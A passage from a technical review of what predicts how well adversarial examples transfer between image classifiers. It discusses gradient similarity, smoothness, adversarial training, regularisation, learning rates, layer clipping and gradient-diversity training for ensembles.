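Gradient similarity and smoothness might predict transfer in real networks even where the bounds built on them are vacuous. Researchers test this by training source models in different ways, using each to attack the same targets, and comparing the success rates with the measured similarity and smoothness.

### Small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, on two-class problems. One dataset contained handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, with 5,900 images to train each target, another 5,900 to train each source and 1,000 to attack. The other, DREBIN, contained Android apps, and the attack added up to 30 features to malware to make it pass as legitimate. The models were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and neural networks with two hidden layers, each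 trained with both strong and weak regularisation. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as targets because they have no gradients.

The experiments measured the length of the target's input gradient, the cosine between the two models' gradients, and the variability of the source's loss. Variability is how much the loss at a given input changes when the source is retrained on a different sample of the data. It differs from smoothness, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the two are related because a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks near each image.

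Strongly regularised sources had less variable losses and transferred better than less regularised ones. On MNIST, the difference had a p-value below 0.01 in all five model families. With ten repetitions per family, the test can give a p-value that low only if the same version transfers better in all ten. On DREBIN, two families had p-values of 0.02, which corresponds to the same version transferring better in nine of the ten repetitions. The direction of the effect is therefore reliable for these models, but the test does not measure its size.

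Gradient similarity also correlated with transfer. Pairs of models with a higher mean cosine similarity between their gradients produced more similar perturbations, and their transferred attacks came closer to the success of direct attacks. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the pairs are not independent because many of them share a model.

Gradient length and variability were comparable only within a model family. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Transfer does not require the target to have a gradient. On MNIST, small perturbations computed on other models easily fooled random forests, which have none. For example, one tree checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On DREBIN, where the attack changes only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

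### A little robustness helps, but too much hurts

Adversarial training trains a model on perturbed images, with a budget that limits the size of the perturbations. Larger budgets produce smoother models. If smoothness alone determined how well attacks transfer from a source model, transfer success would keep rising with the budget.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that transfer success rises and then falls as the source model's adversarial training budget grows. They used ResNet-50 sources to compute targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table gives the success rates of their strongest attack for three training budgets, measured in Euclidean norm. ViT is an image transformer, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

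| Target | No adversarial training | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so random choice of images cannot explain these differences. For all the convolutional targets, success peaked at a budget of about 0.1. The two transformers in the table were still easier to fool at a budget of 1, so the best source depends on the target.

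Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the peak. They trained ResNet-18 sources on CIFAR-10 with seven budgets from 0.01 to 1, and fine-tuned ResNet-50 sources on ImageNette with seven budgets from 0.05 to 5. They repeated every setting with three random seeds and attacked four targets with other architectures on each dataset. For each source, they averaged the gradient cosine and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over a sample of images.

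A small budget helped most on ImageNette. With a limit of 8/255, untargeted success rose from 18.3% to 59.3% against MobileNetV2 and from 28.7% to 52.1% against VGG16. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller and less consistent. Success against VGG16 rose from 71.4% to 82.7%, but success against DenseNet-121 fell from 93.0% to 92.2%, and from 70.7% to 65.3% at 4/255.

The ImageNette attacks showed the same pattern against three commercial image-recognition services. Against Alibaba Cloud at 8/255, a standard source succeeded on 18.6% of images, a source with a budget of 1 on 35.0%, and one with a budget of 5 on 15.6%. At 16/255 the rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the source with a budget of 5 was still worse than the one with a budget of 1 but now better than the standard one. Against Amazon's service at 8/255, the small budget made almost no difference (9.6% compared with 9.4%). All the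 reported rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 images, so this gap may be a single image.

They explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and similarity. As the budget grows from zero, the largest eigenvalue drops steeply and then levels off, while gradient similarity declines gradually over the whole range. At first the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity. Once the source is smooth, a larger budget mostly reduces similarity further.

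They attribute the loss of similarity to a shift in the training data. A source trained on heavily perturbed images learns from a different distribution than a target trained on clean ones, so the two losses respond to different changes in the image. If so, other methods that alter the training data should also lower similarity, even if they are unrelated to robustness.

### Augmentation and regularisation

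Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction with four kinds of data augmentation. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels, cutout masks part of an image, and label smoothing moves some probability from the correct label to the others. All four lowered similarity on CIFAR-10. The mean cosine between a ResNet-18 source and a standard VGG16 target fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with cutout and to between 0.035 and 0.047 with the other three, which all change the labels. On ImageNette, cutout had little effect on similarity, possibly because the source models there had already learned from full images before fine-tuning.

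Transfer fell too. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the strongest setting of each method reduced attack success against VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 71.4% to 53.1% with cutout, 46.8% with label smoothing, 27.6% with mixup and 15.7% with CutMix. Label smoothing made the models smoother on both datasets but still reduced transfer, so greater smoothness does not preserve transfer when similarity falls this far. The other three methods mostly made CIFAR-10 models less smooth and had no consistent effect on the smoothness of ImageNette models.

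The regularisation methods leave the training data unchanged. Input-gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss, and Jacobian regularisation does the same for the input gradients of the network's raw outputs. Weight-gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights at which small changes do not raise the training loss much. All four methods generally made the models smoother, with input-gradient and Jacobian regularisation having the largest effect. SAM produced the highest similarity of the four.

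The next table compares these CIFAR-10 sources against VGG16.

| Source training | Mean cosine with VGG16 | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Weight-gradient | 0.153 | 52.5% | 87.1% |
| Input-gradient | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Jacobian | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and input-gradient | 0.153 | 58.2% | 95.5% |
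| SAM and Jacobian | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

Even the highest mean cosine, 0.219, is far too low for the lower bound to guarantee anything. Yet at 4/255, the three sources with the highest cosines also have the three highest success rates. At 8/255, input-gradient regularisation overtakes Jacobian regularisation despite having a lower cosine.

Input-gradient regularisation left the cosine almost unchanged but raised success by 13 points at the smaller radius and 22 at the larger one, so similarity at the clean image cannot account for the increase. The increase could come from smoothness, since a direction computed on a smoother source should stay useful over a longer distance, or from something else the regularisation changed.

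The ranking of methods also depends on the dataset. Across four targets and three perturbation limits, SAM beat Jacobian regularisation in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 and lost all 12 on ImageNette. With only three seeds, some differences between methods are uncertain. Against VGG16 on ImageNette at 8/255, input-gradient regularisation had a mean success rate of 62.5%, with an error bar of 14.3 points, and SAM had 58.7%.

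### How strong are the correlations?

For each target and perturbation limit, Zhang and colleagues correlated the sources' success rates with their similarity and smoothness. They also fitted a linear regression on both quantities. The values below are averages of their results over the four targets on each dataset. Positive correlations mean that more similar or smoother sources transferred better.

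| Dataset and limit | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with smoothness | Share of variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 84% |
| ImageNette, 4/255 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 77% |
| ImageNette, 8/255 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 78% |
| ImageNette, 16/255 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 79% |

Smoothness matters more as perturbations grow. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, similarity alone explains about 80% of the variation in success between sources, and smoothness adds 9 percentage points. At 16/255, similarity explains 50% and smoothness adds 34 points. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which curvature matters more for longer perturbations.

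These are strong correlations, but they don't show how well the two quantities would predict the success of a new source. The regression was fitted separately for each target and limit, and evaluated on the same models it was fitted to. Also, augmented models have low similarity and low success, while regularised ones mostly have higher values of both, so a high overall correlation may largely reflect the difference between these groups. Within a group, similarity could be much less informative.

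An attacker cannot measure similarity to an unknown target, so Zhang and colleagues compared their ResNet-18 sources with one another and looked for training methods whose models aligned well with most of the others. This led them to combine SAM with input-space regularisation, which transferred best on both datasets. Choosing a source this way relies on the unknown target resembling the models in the comparison.

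### Correlation and cause

Every training method in these experiments changes several properties at once, so their separate effects on transfer are hard to isolate. For example, the method in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* is designed to increase agreement between models, but it also changes other properties.

The 2023 paper reports that aligning a source model with another model improved transfer, but also made the source's input gradients smaller and its loss flatter. The improvement could therefore come from similarity, smoothness or both.

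Differences in the source models' accuracy probably don't explain the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. All the sources were fairly accurate, and the correlation between accuracy and transfer success stayed between −0.26 and 0.29. Strong CutMix raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 95.9% but made transfer much worse.

Sources with higher similarity to the target do not always transfer better either. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a VGG16 target trained with mixup. A standard source had a mean cosine similarity of 0.038 with this target, while a source trained with mixup had 0.160. But the standard source fooled the target on 69.3% of images, and the mixup source on 54.4%. Mixup models are less smooth on CIFAR-10, which may explain the reversal and would fit the idea of a trade-off between similarity and smoothness.

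The smoothness measure also depends on a network's confidence, which can change without affecting transfer. Suppose a two-class ReLU network gives the true label a score of 0.9, and someone halves its raw outputs. The score drops to 0.75, and by the earlier formula the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian falls by 48%, which nearly doubles the measured smoothness. The direction of the input gradient stays the same at every point, so an attack that takes steps of fixed length along the gradient or its sign produces the same perturbation, and transfer does not change. A correlation between this eigenvalue and transfer must therefore reflect changes in the network other than the scale of its outputs.

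One candidate is the set of image patterns that the models use. Springer and colleagues argue that slightly robust networks rely on patterns that many other networks also use, while highly robust networks do not use the fragile patterns that ordinary targets depend on. To test this, they made perturbations that imitate another image's features in the source's second-to-last layer. Slightly robust sources transferred these features to other networks better than standard or highly robust ones did. Shared patterns would also make gradients more similar, so this account is compatible with the trade-off.

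*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) links transfer to how sharply the source's training loss changes with its weights. Stopping a source's training early improves transfer, commonly attributed to networks learning robust features before fragile ones, but the paper's evidence tends to contradict this explanation. SAM, which trains for a flatter loss, outperformed early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points. However, flatness with respect to the weights is different from smoothness with respect to the image, and Zhang and colleagues found that methods promoting flatness had only a modest effect on smoothness.

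An experiment to isolate smoothness would need sources with the same accuracy, gradient length and similarity to the target, but different curvature along the attack path. The comparison between standard training and input-gradient regularisation comes closest, because the cosines match. But the regularisation also shortens the gradients by design, and test accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.8%.

### Transformers and larger datasets

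Adversarial examples made on transformers often transfer poorly, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' usual training partly explains this. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, examples made on a standard ViT-B/16 fooled six convolutional targets on an average of 39% of images, compared with 61% for examples made on a version trained with SAM. For ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, the averages were 39% and 55%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of SAM, because the standard versions were pre-trained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with mixup and other augmentation, while the SAM versions were trained from scratch on ImageNet.

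Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared adversarially trained and standard sources on a larger scale. They adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer architectures, then tested attacks from eight small sources on 16 larger targets, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Each entry below is the targets' mean accuracy under attack over 32 source-target pairs, so lower values mean better transfer.

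| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Replacing a standard source with an adversarially trained one lowered accuracy by an average of 35 points on adversarially trained targets but by only 6 on standard ones. Both averages come from four sources of each kind. The standard models came from a public library, so their training may have differed in other ways. The experiment supports the claim that robustness can improve a source, but it does not test whether too much robustness makes a source worse, because all the adversarially trained models used the same training procedure.

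The much larger effect on robust targets fits measurements of their gradients. *RobustBlack* (2024) averaged the gradient cosine over 1,000 ImageNet images for each pair of models and found that robust targets align better with robust sources than with standard ones, even across different architectures and sizes. Better alignment can identify the better source even when the attack is unlikely to succeed. Robust sources improved attacks on robust targets by up to 6.42%, but success against the strongest defence, a large Swin transformer, still reached only 12.5%.

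In that study, robust sources did worse than standard ones against standard targets, whereas Awad and colleagues found a small improvement. The rise and fall that Springer and colleagues found could explain the difference if the sources varied in robustness, but so could differences in the attacks.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no relationship between a source's robustness and transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong direct attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this sample could easily miss a real effect. A linear correlation would also be close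 to zero if transfer first rose and then fell with robustness.

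## Does a smoother target resist transferred attacks?

*TRS* concludes that defenders should make their models smoother, because a smaller β lowers the upper bound on transfer. Zimmer and Karame conclude from the same bound that a less smooth target is safer from transferred attacks. In their experiments, the targets they expected to be less smooth did resist better.

### The ceiling with separate constants

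Zimmer and Karame split the ceiling into one term for each model. With κ = √((1 + S_high)/2) as before, it is

ξ_F/[ℓ_min,F − εB_F(1 + κ) − σ̄_F ε²] + ξ_G/[ℓ_min,G − εB_G(1 + κ) − σ̄_G ε²],

where σ̄ is the largest curvature at the clean images. Their Proposition 1 states that this ceiling falls when the target becomes less smooth, meaning that σ̄_G rises.

With everything else fixed, a larger σ̄_G raises the upper bound, so the proposition holds only if gradient similarity falls enough to compensate. If G's curvature rises by Δ, the denominator of G's term falls by ε²Δ, while a fall in κ increases it by εB_G times that fall. G's term therefore decreases only if κ falls by more than εΔ/B_G. The sum can decrease with a somewhat smaller fall in κ, because F's term also shrinks.

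The next table shows the size of this trade-off, where β is the curvature. It assumes ε = 0.8, ℓ_min = 4, B = 2, a mean loss of 0.05 for each model, and β = 0.2 for F.

| β of the target | Ceiling at S_high = 0.25 | Ceiling at S_high = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 0.107 | 0.093 |
| 0.6 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.123 |
| 2.0 | None | None |

If similarity falls from 0.25 to 0, the target's β can rise from 0.2 to 0.57 before the upper bound on transfer increases. Above 0.57, the rougher target has the higher bound even though its gradients are perpendicular to the source's. This test is generous because 0.25 and 0 are roughly the medians that Zimmer and Karame measured at high and low learning rates, whereas the formula uses suprema.

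The paper argues in its main text that weaker regularisation reduces both smoothness and similarity, and that this lowers the upper bound on transfer. But the loss of smoothness raises the bound, and the paper never compares the sizes of the two effects. Its appendix derives the split formula but does not show that similarity falls by enough to outweigh the loss of smoothness. The paper plots the curvature at 100 CIFAR-10 images and the cosines at 10,000, but does not put either into the formula.

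Zhang and colleagues found that making a model smoother through regularisation does not always make it more similar to a standard target. Jacobian regularisation made models smoother and more similar to the target, while label smoothing made them smoother but less similar.

Zimmer and Karame also argue that smooth targets resist query-based attacks, in which the attacker has no source model and repeatedly tests inputs on the target itself. For this they use an inequality from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. If a model's loss has to rise by c before it errs, its gradient has length ‖g‖ and its curvature is σ, the smallest perturbation that fools it has a length of at least

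c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

With c = 0.343 and ‖g‖ = 2, this safe distance shrinks from 0.148 to 0.083 as σ rises from 0.8 to 3. The inequality covers every perturbation that fools the model, including transferred ones, so a rougher target has a smaller guaranteed safe distance against both direct and transferred attacks. It can still resist transferred attacks better than a smoother target if the source's gradients differ enough from its own to point the attacker in the wrong direction.

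### What lower learning rates did

The experiments don't depend on the proposition. Zimmer and Karame varied the target's learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size. Earlier research had found that lower learning rates lead to sharper minima, where the loss changes quickly with the weights, and had linked this sharpness to curvature with respect to the input. On Zimmer and Karame's 100 images, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian did tend to rise as the learning rate fell.

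Most targets were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The transferred attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. Its ten source models had various architectures and were all trained with default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. The query-based attack had 500 queries per image. Both attacks used 1,000 test images, and each result is an average over three training runs. The table gives the accuracy of a single network.

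| Learning rate of the target | Clean images | Transferred attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

At the default rate, the transferred attack fooled the target on almost every image. If it also fooled one of the sources nearly every time, any correct upper bound on the transfer probability for that pair must be around 0.95 or higher. The formula can then do little to rank targets, so this experiment cannot confirm either reading of it.

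The headline improvements of "up to 64%" and "up to 28%" are percentage points, and both come from an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a separate third of the data. The ensemble's accuracy under the transferred attack rose from 2% at learning rates of 0.2 and 0.4 to 66% at 0.001. The gain is 59 points when measured from the default rate, where accuracy was 7%. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Under the query-based attack, accuracy rose from 20% at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1, but clean accuracy also rose, from 75% to 92%. Dividing by clean accuracy mostly corrects for this, and the share of correct predictions that survived the attack still rose from 27% to 52%.

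The effect was smaller on ImageNet. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the target's accuracy under the transferred attack by 10 points, from 11% to 21%, but reduced its clean accuracy by 13 points, from 69% to 56%.

A low learning rate protected targets from these ten sources, but the results do not show that curvature was responsible. The lower rate also brought the median cosine close to 0, where a step along the source's gradient has almost no first-order effect on the target's loss.

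Lower confidence may explain part of the measured rise in curvature, because it can raise the largest eigenvalue even when the raw outputs depend on the image in the same way as before. A network with 83% accuracy is probably less confident than one with 95%, although Zimmer and Karame do not report confidence.

Two of their other results suggest that the mismatch in training between the sources and the target matters more than the target's roughness. The first concerns weight decay, which penalises large weights and, they say, makes networks smoother. Reducing weight decay from the default of 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised a single network's accuracy under the transferred attack from 0% to 41%, as they predicted. But increasing it to 0.01 also raised the accuracy, to 11%, although a smoother target should have been at least as easy to fool. In both cases the network's training differed more from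 the sources' training, and its clean accuracy dropped.

The second result comes from splitting the training data. At the default learning rate, ensembles of three, five and seven networks trained on separate parts of the data had accuracies of 7%, 45% and 63% under the transferred attack. Ensembles of the same sizes trained on all the data stayed at 0%. Zimmer and Karame attribute the gain to the members' different data and sharper minima, which make their gradients less similar. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that a large gain is possible without lowering the learning rate.

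Smooth targets can also resist these sources better than rough ones. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for a compromise between resisting the two attacks. The best single network, trained with a slightly higher learning rate but a larger batch and weaker weight decay than the default, reached 51% under the transferred attack and 30% under the query-based one. An adversarially trained network reached 69% and 68%, with clean accuracy only one point lower. Adversarial training generally makes networks smoother, so a target need not be rough to resist transfer. However, this training takes much more computation, up to 40 GPU hours per model.

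### Clipped networks and the choice of source

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instead limited B by clipping the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. This made individual ResNet-18 networks harder to fool but raised the conditional transfer rate between them.

They suggest that clipping restricts the networks that training can produce, so separately trained networks end up more alike. An experiment in their appendix varies both the source and the target. The entries below are the accuracies of three-member ensembles on attacked CIFAR-10 images that the ensembles classified correctly before the attack. LOTOS, a training method described later, also clips the layers to 1.0.

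| Source | Ordinary target | Target clipped to 1.0 | LOTOS target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Clipped to 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Clipped to 1.2 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| Clipped to 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Clipped to 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |

Clipping the target doubled its accuracy against attacks transferred from an ordinary source. It made no clear difference when the source was clipped to the same value, and the clipped target did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the attacks came from the most strongly clipped source. In this experiment, whether a smoother target resisted transfer depended on the source, since the targets and the measure stayed the same.

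This reversal isn't visible in the paper's main comparisons because they average over ordinary and clipped sources. For instance, the clipped ensemble's accuracy of 26.4% is the average of 39.0% against attacks from the ordinary source and 13.9% against attacks from the clipped source. The ordinary ensemble averages 16.4%, and nearly all of the ten-point difference comes from the ordinary source. Combining clipped networks didn't help much either, since a single clipped network already had an accuracy of 26.2%.

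The proposed remedy, Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training Robust Ensembles (LOTOS), makes corresponding layers of different ensemble members sensitive to different directions. For each layer, the method finds the input direction that the layer stretches most and feeds it to the corresponding layer of every other member. If the output is longer than a chosen limit, the method adds the excess to the training loss. Suppose the limit is 0.8 and one layer stretches (1, 0) by a factor of 1 and (0, 1) by a factor of 0.2. The penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the other member's layer stretches (1, 0) most, and zero if it stretches (0, 1) most.

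The method normally controls only this one direction per layer. According to a theorem in the paper, controlling it in simple convolutional layers also nearly controls the next most stretched directions. The proof assumes that the directions a layer stretches most have neighbouring spatial frequencies, which is not always true. For example, a filter that adds pixels two positions apart doubles both a uniform row of pixels and a row of alternating signs. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels turns the uniform row into zeros but still doubles the alternating row. For a row of 1,024 pixels, the theorem would limit the second filter's stretching of the alternating row to a factor of about 0.33, but the actual factor is 2.

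The case for using one direction therefore rests on experiments. Controlling 15 directions instead of one lowered the conditional transfer rate by less than one percentage point. Using random directions gave a rate close to that of clipping alone, so the choice of direction matters. Applying the method to only the first layer worked about as well as applying it to all convolutional layers, so it can be used with ensembles of different architectures.

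LOTOS reduced the conditional transfer rate by about 20%, but also slightly reduced the accuracy and robustness of individual members. In the table, it improved on clipping alone by 4.8 to 7.3 points against every source. Averaged over ordinary and clipped sources, accuracy rose from 32.2% with three LOTOS networks to 45.1% with nine, but only from 26.4% to 27.5% with clipped networks. The benefit was much smaller in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a network and interferes with clipping. With batch normalisation, a three-member LOTOS ensemble reached 36.3% and a clipped one 35.2%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

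### Do different definitions explain the disagreement?

The results may differ because the papers change different properties. *TRS* training and clipping both limit gradient length, while Zimmer and Karame measure curvature, so advice to reduce B and advice to raise β need not conflict. But Zimmer and Karame do not report their targets' gradient lengths, so we cannot tell from their data whether the rougher targets also had short gradients. The distinction also does not explain why, in the clipping experiment, the same change to the target had different effects depending on the source.

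Clipping also controls B only loosely. ResNet-18 has eight blocks that add their input to their output, so each block can double the difference between two images even if all its layers are clipped to 1. Across all eight blocks, clipping guarantees only that the difference grows by at most a factor of 2⁸ = 256. The networks may be far less sensitive than that, but because B is unknown, the experiment tests only the effect of clipping.

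The choice between joint and conditional transfer rates explains even less here, because the accuracies in the table do not depend on whether the attack fooled the source. A conditional rate could rise simply because clipped sources are harder to fool, which leaves a smaller set of images that are easy to attack on both models. But shared vulnerability also increases without conditioning on success against the source. When both source and target were ordinary, the attack succeeded on 80.7% of the images that the target had classified correctly, compared with 86.1% when both were clipped to 1.0. Zimmer and Karame also report the target's accuracy on all attacked images, so a conditional rate cannot be the reason for their result.

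### Shared weaknesses

The evidence best supports a third explanation, that smoothing makes a target harder to fool in general but also makes it share more weaknesses with models smoothed the same way. The first-order rise in the target's loss, ε‖g_G‖ cos θ, can reflect both effects. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary target has a gradient of length 2, and its cosine with an ordinary source's gradient is 0.2, so the rise is 0.4ε. If smoothing halves the length of the target's gradient and leaves the cosine unchanged, the rise drops to 0.2ε. With a source smoothed the same way, the cosine might be 0.4, and the rise would again be 0.4ε. The clipping table shows the same pattern.

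Adversarial training produces the same pattern on ImageNet. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained targets did better than standard ones against attacks from standard sources, but worse against attacks from adversarially trained sources. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which may explain part of the worse result. Among adversarially trained models, accuracy under attack fell to 9.0% between convolutional networks and 12.0% between transformers, so the effect appeared in both types of architecture. These experiments changed the whole training procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of B or β.

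*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes a measure that separates a target's general robustness from the weaknesses it shares with the source model. It divides the success rate of the transferred attack by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. If a direct attack fools an ordinary target on 90% of images and a transferred attack fools it on 45%, the ratio is 0.5. If the rates for a robust target are 40% and 30%, the ratio is 0.75. The robust target is safer, but an attacker who has only the source model can exploit a larger share of its remaining weakness. The paper finds weak transfer between robust and non-robust models of the same architecture and stronger transfer between robust models of different architectures.

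The same paper notes that attackers can often obtain a matching source because defenders tend to use published methods. Its experiments used purifiers, which process an image to remove perturbations before a classifier sees it. Attacks computed through one diffusion-based purifier succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images against other filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers, when each pixel value could change by at most 4/255. All the purifiers were paired with the same classifier, which makes the attack easier than it would be against an unknown system.

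This explanation could also cover the learning-rate results, but nobody has tested it there. All ten of Zimmer and Karame's sources used the default learning rate, so an attacker who trained a source at 0.0002 might remove much of the target's 49% accuracy. A low success rate from such a source would be hard to interpret by itself, because rougher sources generally produce less transferable attacks. A proper test would attack default and low-rate targets from both default and low-rate sources. If roughness itself protects the low-rate target, it should be more accurate than the default target against both kinds of source. If the mismatch protects it, that advantage should shrink or reverse against low-rate sources.

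## Does making the gradients of an ensemble's members differ protect it?

An ensemble runs an image through several classifiers, called its members, and averages their scores. If the members have different weaknesses, a perturbation that fools one may leave the others correct, so the average can stay correct. Yang and colleagues used their theorems to design a training method that makes the members' gradients less similar.

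An attacker can compute a perturbation on a source model outside the ensemble (a transferred attack) or, with access to every member, on the ensemble's combined output (a white-box attack). A defence can stop transferred attacks and still fail against white-box ones.

### How far can one perturbation move every member?

Take N members whose gradients at an image all have the same pairwise cosine c, and let u₁, …, u_N be the unit vectors along them. If a perturbation δ of length ε has a component of at least a along each vector, its dot product with their sum is at least Na. That dot product cannot exceed ε times the length of the sum, which is √(N + N(N − 1)c). Therefore

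a ≤ ε√((1 + (N − 1)c)/N),

and a step along the sum reaches this limit. For two members, this is the limit on shared perturbations from the proof of the upper bound. For N perpendicular gradients, it is ε/√N. One perturbation can therefore have a component of 58% of its length along each of three perpendicular gradients, and 32% along each of ten.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, ask how long a perturbation must be to lower every member's score for its predicted label by τ. If every gradient has length l, the shortest such perturbation has, to first order, length

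(τ/l) √(N/(1 + (N − 1)c)).

Fooling a single member takes a perturbation of length τ/l, so the square root is the factor by which the ensemble increases the required length. If the gradients differ in length or in pairwise cosine, the formula still gives a lower bound when c is the largest pairwise cosine and l is the greatest gradient length.

Their theorem as printed contains a slip. It requires each score to change by at least τ in either direction, and states that no finite perturbation can do this when two gradients are opposed. But a step of length τ/l along one of the gradients changes both scores by τ, one up and one down. The theorem is correct if all the scores have to fall, which is how the paper sets up the problem.

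The pairwise cosines of N unit vectors cannot all be below −1/(N − 1), because the squared length of their sum would then be negative. When they all equal that value, the sum is zero, and no perturbation can lower every score to first order. This protection largely disappears if the attacker needs to fool only a majority. The table gives how many times longer the shortest perturbation is than for a single member.

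| Pairwise cosine | All of 3 members | 2 of 3 members | All of 5 members | 3 of 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 1.89 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| −0.25 | 2.45 | 1.63 | No limit | 2.45 |

If the cosine c between members' gradients stays above zero, adding members can lengthen the perturbation an attacker needs by a factor of at most 1/√c. With a cosine of 0.25, even a thousand members cannot make it more than twice as long.

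Unequal gradient lengths weaken an ensemble that averages its scores. Suppose three perpendicular gradients have lengths 4, 1 and 1. Lowering every score by τ takes a perturbation of length 1.44τ, but lowering the average score by τ takes only 0.71τ, because most of the drop can come from the first member. Dabouei and colleagues therefore add a loss that makes the members' gradients equally long at each image. They argue that without it, a white-box attacker can defeat the ensemble through its few most sensitive members.

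These results hold for the Euclidean norm. Under a per-pixel limit, as in most of the experiments, perpendicular gradients may give no first-order protection at all. If two members have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the perturbation (ε, ε) raises each loss by ε, as much as any attack on that member alone could. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also perpendicular, no shared perturbation can raise both losses by more than ε, half of what an attack on either member alone could achieve. The cosine is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used on its own to tell them apart.

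Curvature also creates adversarial directions that the gradients at the clean image do not show. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that fool a standard Inception v3 network and found more than 50 for 30% of the tested images. A training loss that pushes apart only one gradient per member leaves most of these directions unconstrained.

### Which losses push the gradients apart?

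Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, introduced the gradient alignment loss, or GAL. For each image, it takes the cosine between the gradients of every pair of members and combines them as

GAL = log Σ exp(cosine of the pair),

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine, which is harder to minimise directly. Three members with cosines of 0.6, 0 and 0 have a GAL of 1.34, and three with cosines of 0.2 have 1.30, although the mean cosine is the same. Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times GAL.

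They replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. With ordinary ReLU, many entries of the input gradient are zero, so many products in the cosine are also zero and provide no training signal.

For two members, the stated ideal is a cosine of −1 between their gradients. Dabouei and colleagues object that GAL does not account for the limit of −1/(N − 1) in larger ensembles, which they say makes training fluctuate. Their own loss averages the squared distance of each cosine from that limit. But GAL has the same minimum, because its sum of exponentials is smallest for a given mean cosine when all the cosines are equal, and the mean cannot fall below −1/(N − 1). The two losses do behave differently during training. At the minimum, the squared loss no longer pushes on the individual cosines, whereas GAL still pushes each one down, and they cannot all fall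 further only because their mean has reached its limit.

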